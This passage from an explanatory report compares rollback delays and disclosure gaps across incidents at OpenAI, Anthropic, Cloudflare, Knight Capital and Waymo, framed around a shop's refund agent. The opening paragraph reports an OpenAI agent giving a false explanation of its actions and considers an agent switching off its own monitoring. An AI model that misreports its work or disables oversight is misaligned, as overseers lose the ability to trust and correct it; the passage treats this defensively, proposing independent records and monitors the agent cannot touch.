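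The shop should give little weight to the agent's own explanation, since one of OpenAI's agents gave a false one. It needs a record that the agent cannot change, such as the payment company's list of refunds. It should also run the gate and its monitors under an account that the agent cannot use. Rolling back to an earlier prompt is a weak remedy here, because the same model may behave the same way again. If an independent record confirms that the agent switched off its monitoring, the shop should treat this as a critical policy event and stop the agent, even if every refund was correct.

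### Triggers, delays and outcomes

The delays below run from the start of the fault to the response that ended most of the harm, unless noted.

| Case | Possible trigger | Delay | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts before release | About 3 days to the prompt change, 5 to full rollback | Prompt change, then rollback | Helped, but late |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Answer quality by type of server | 30 days to the first fix | Corrected routing | Helped, but late; an older model would not have |
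| Claude, corrupted words | Unexpected characters in answers | 8 days | Rollback | Helped, but late |
| Cloudflare, November | Error rate | 3 hours | Stopped new files, restored an old one | Helped once engineers knew the cause |
| Cloudflare, December | Error rate | 25 minutes | Reversed the use of a kill switch | Helped quickly |
| Knight Capital | Automatic position limit | 45 minutes until the orders stopped | Removed new code during the incident | Removal did harm |
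| Waymo | Surge in requests for help | 55 minutes from the surge to suspension | Suspended service, cleared cars | Individual stops did harm; suspension helped |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Silence from one agent's monitor | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Faults that produced error pages led to action within hours, while faults in answer quality lasted days or weeks. The shop's bad refunds are more like the faults in answer quality.

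Most of the delay came from working out what was wrong. In Cloudflare's November outage, engineers took 129 minutes to become confident about the cause and another 53 to restore the old file. If they could have restored it in five minutes, as AWS recommends for agents, the outage would still have lasted more than two hours. Faster diagnosis, or a limit that works without a diagnosis, would have saved more time.

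In the successful reversals, the operator undid a recent change while the conditions in which the old version had worked still existed. Those conditions were gone at Knight because the flagged orders kept coming.

### What companies leave out

These cases cannot show how often rollbacks work. Suppose a company makes 1,000 faulty releases in a year, its gate reverses 990 within minutes, and the company publishes reports on the five worst of the ten that escape. A reader would see five late responses and no early ones, although the gate worked 99% of the time. A company whose gate caught only half of its faulty releases could have a public record that looks identical if it also published only its five worst failures. Cloudflare releases software several times a day with automatic rollback, and the rollbacks that work are unlikely to get a public report.

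Companies also decide how much to explain, so published explanations cover Cloudflare's mistakes in far more detail than Baidu's. Anthropic notes that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Baidu had not published the cause of the Wuhan stoppage, though its cars were running again in some outer districts.

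In its first account, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed 7,000 intersections but did not give the number of stops. On January 9, 2026, its representative refused to give regulators that number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed it three weeks later. At the city hearing in March, Waymo still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, the figure that best measures the harm.

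Even published figures can conflict. Prince's timeline implies about three hours of serious disruption at Cloudflare in November, while the company's later plan gives two hours and ten minutes. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced on September 12 that the company had mitigated all three faults and saw no ongoing issues, but the routing correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16. Outside bodies can also make errors. SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis when Waymo had 829 in the area, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

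Regulators can reduce these problems by setting definitions before incidents occur. California had already defined a stoppage as a halt of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so Waymo had a defined figure to disclose and could not choose a more flattering one. A similar rule for agents could require operators to report every automatic stop and rollback above a certain size, including those that worked and those that later proved unnecessary. The shop can start by keeping its own log of these events.
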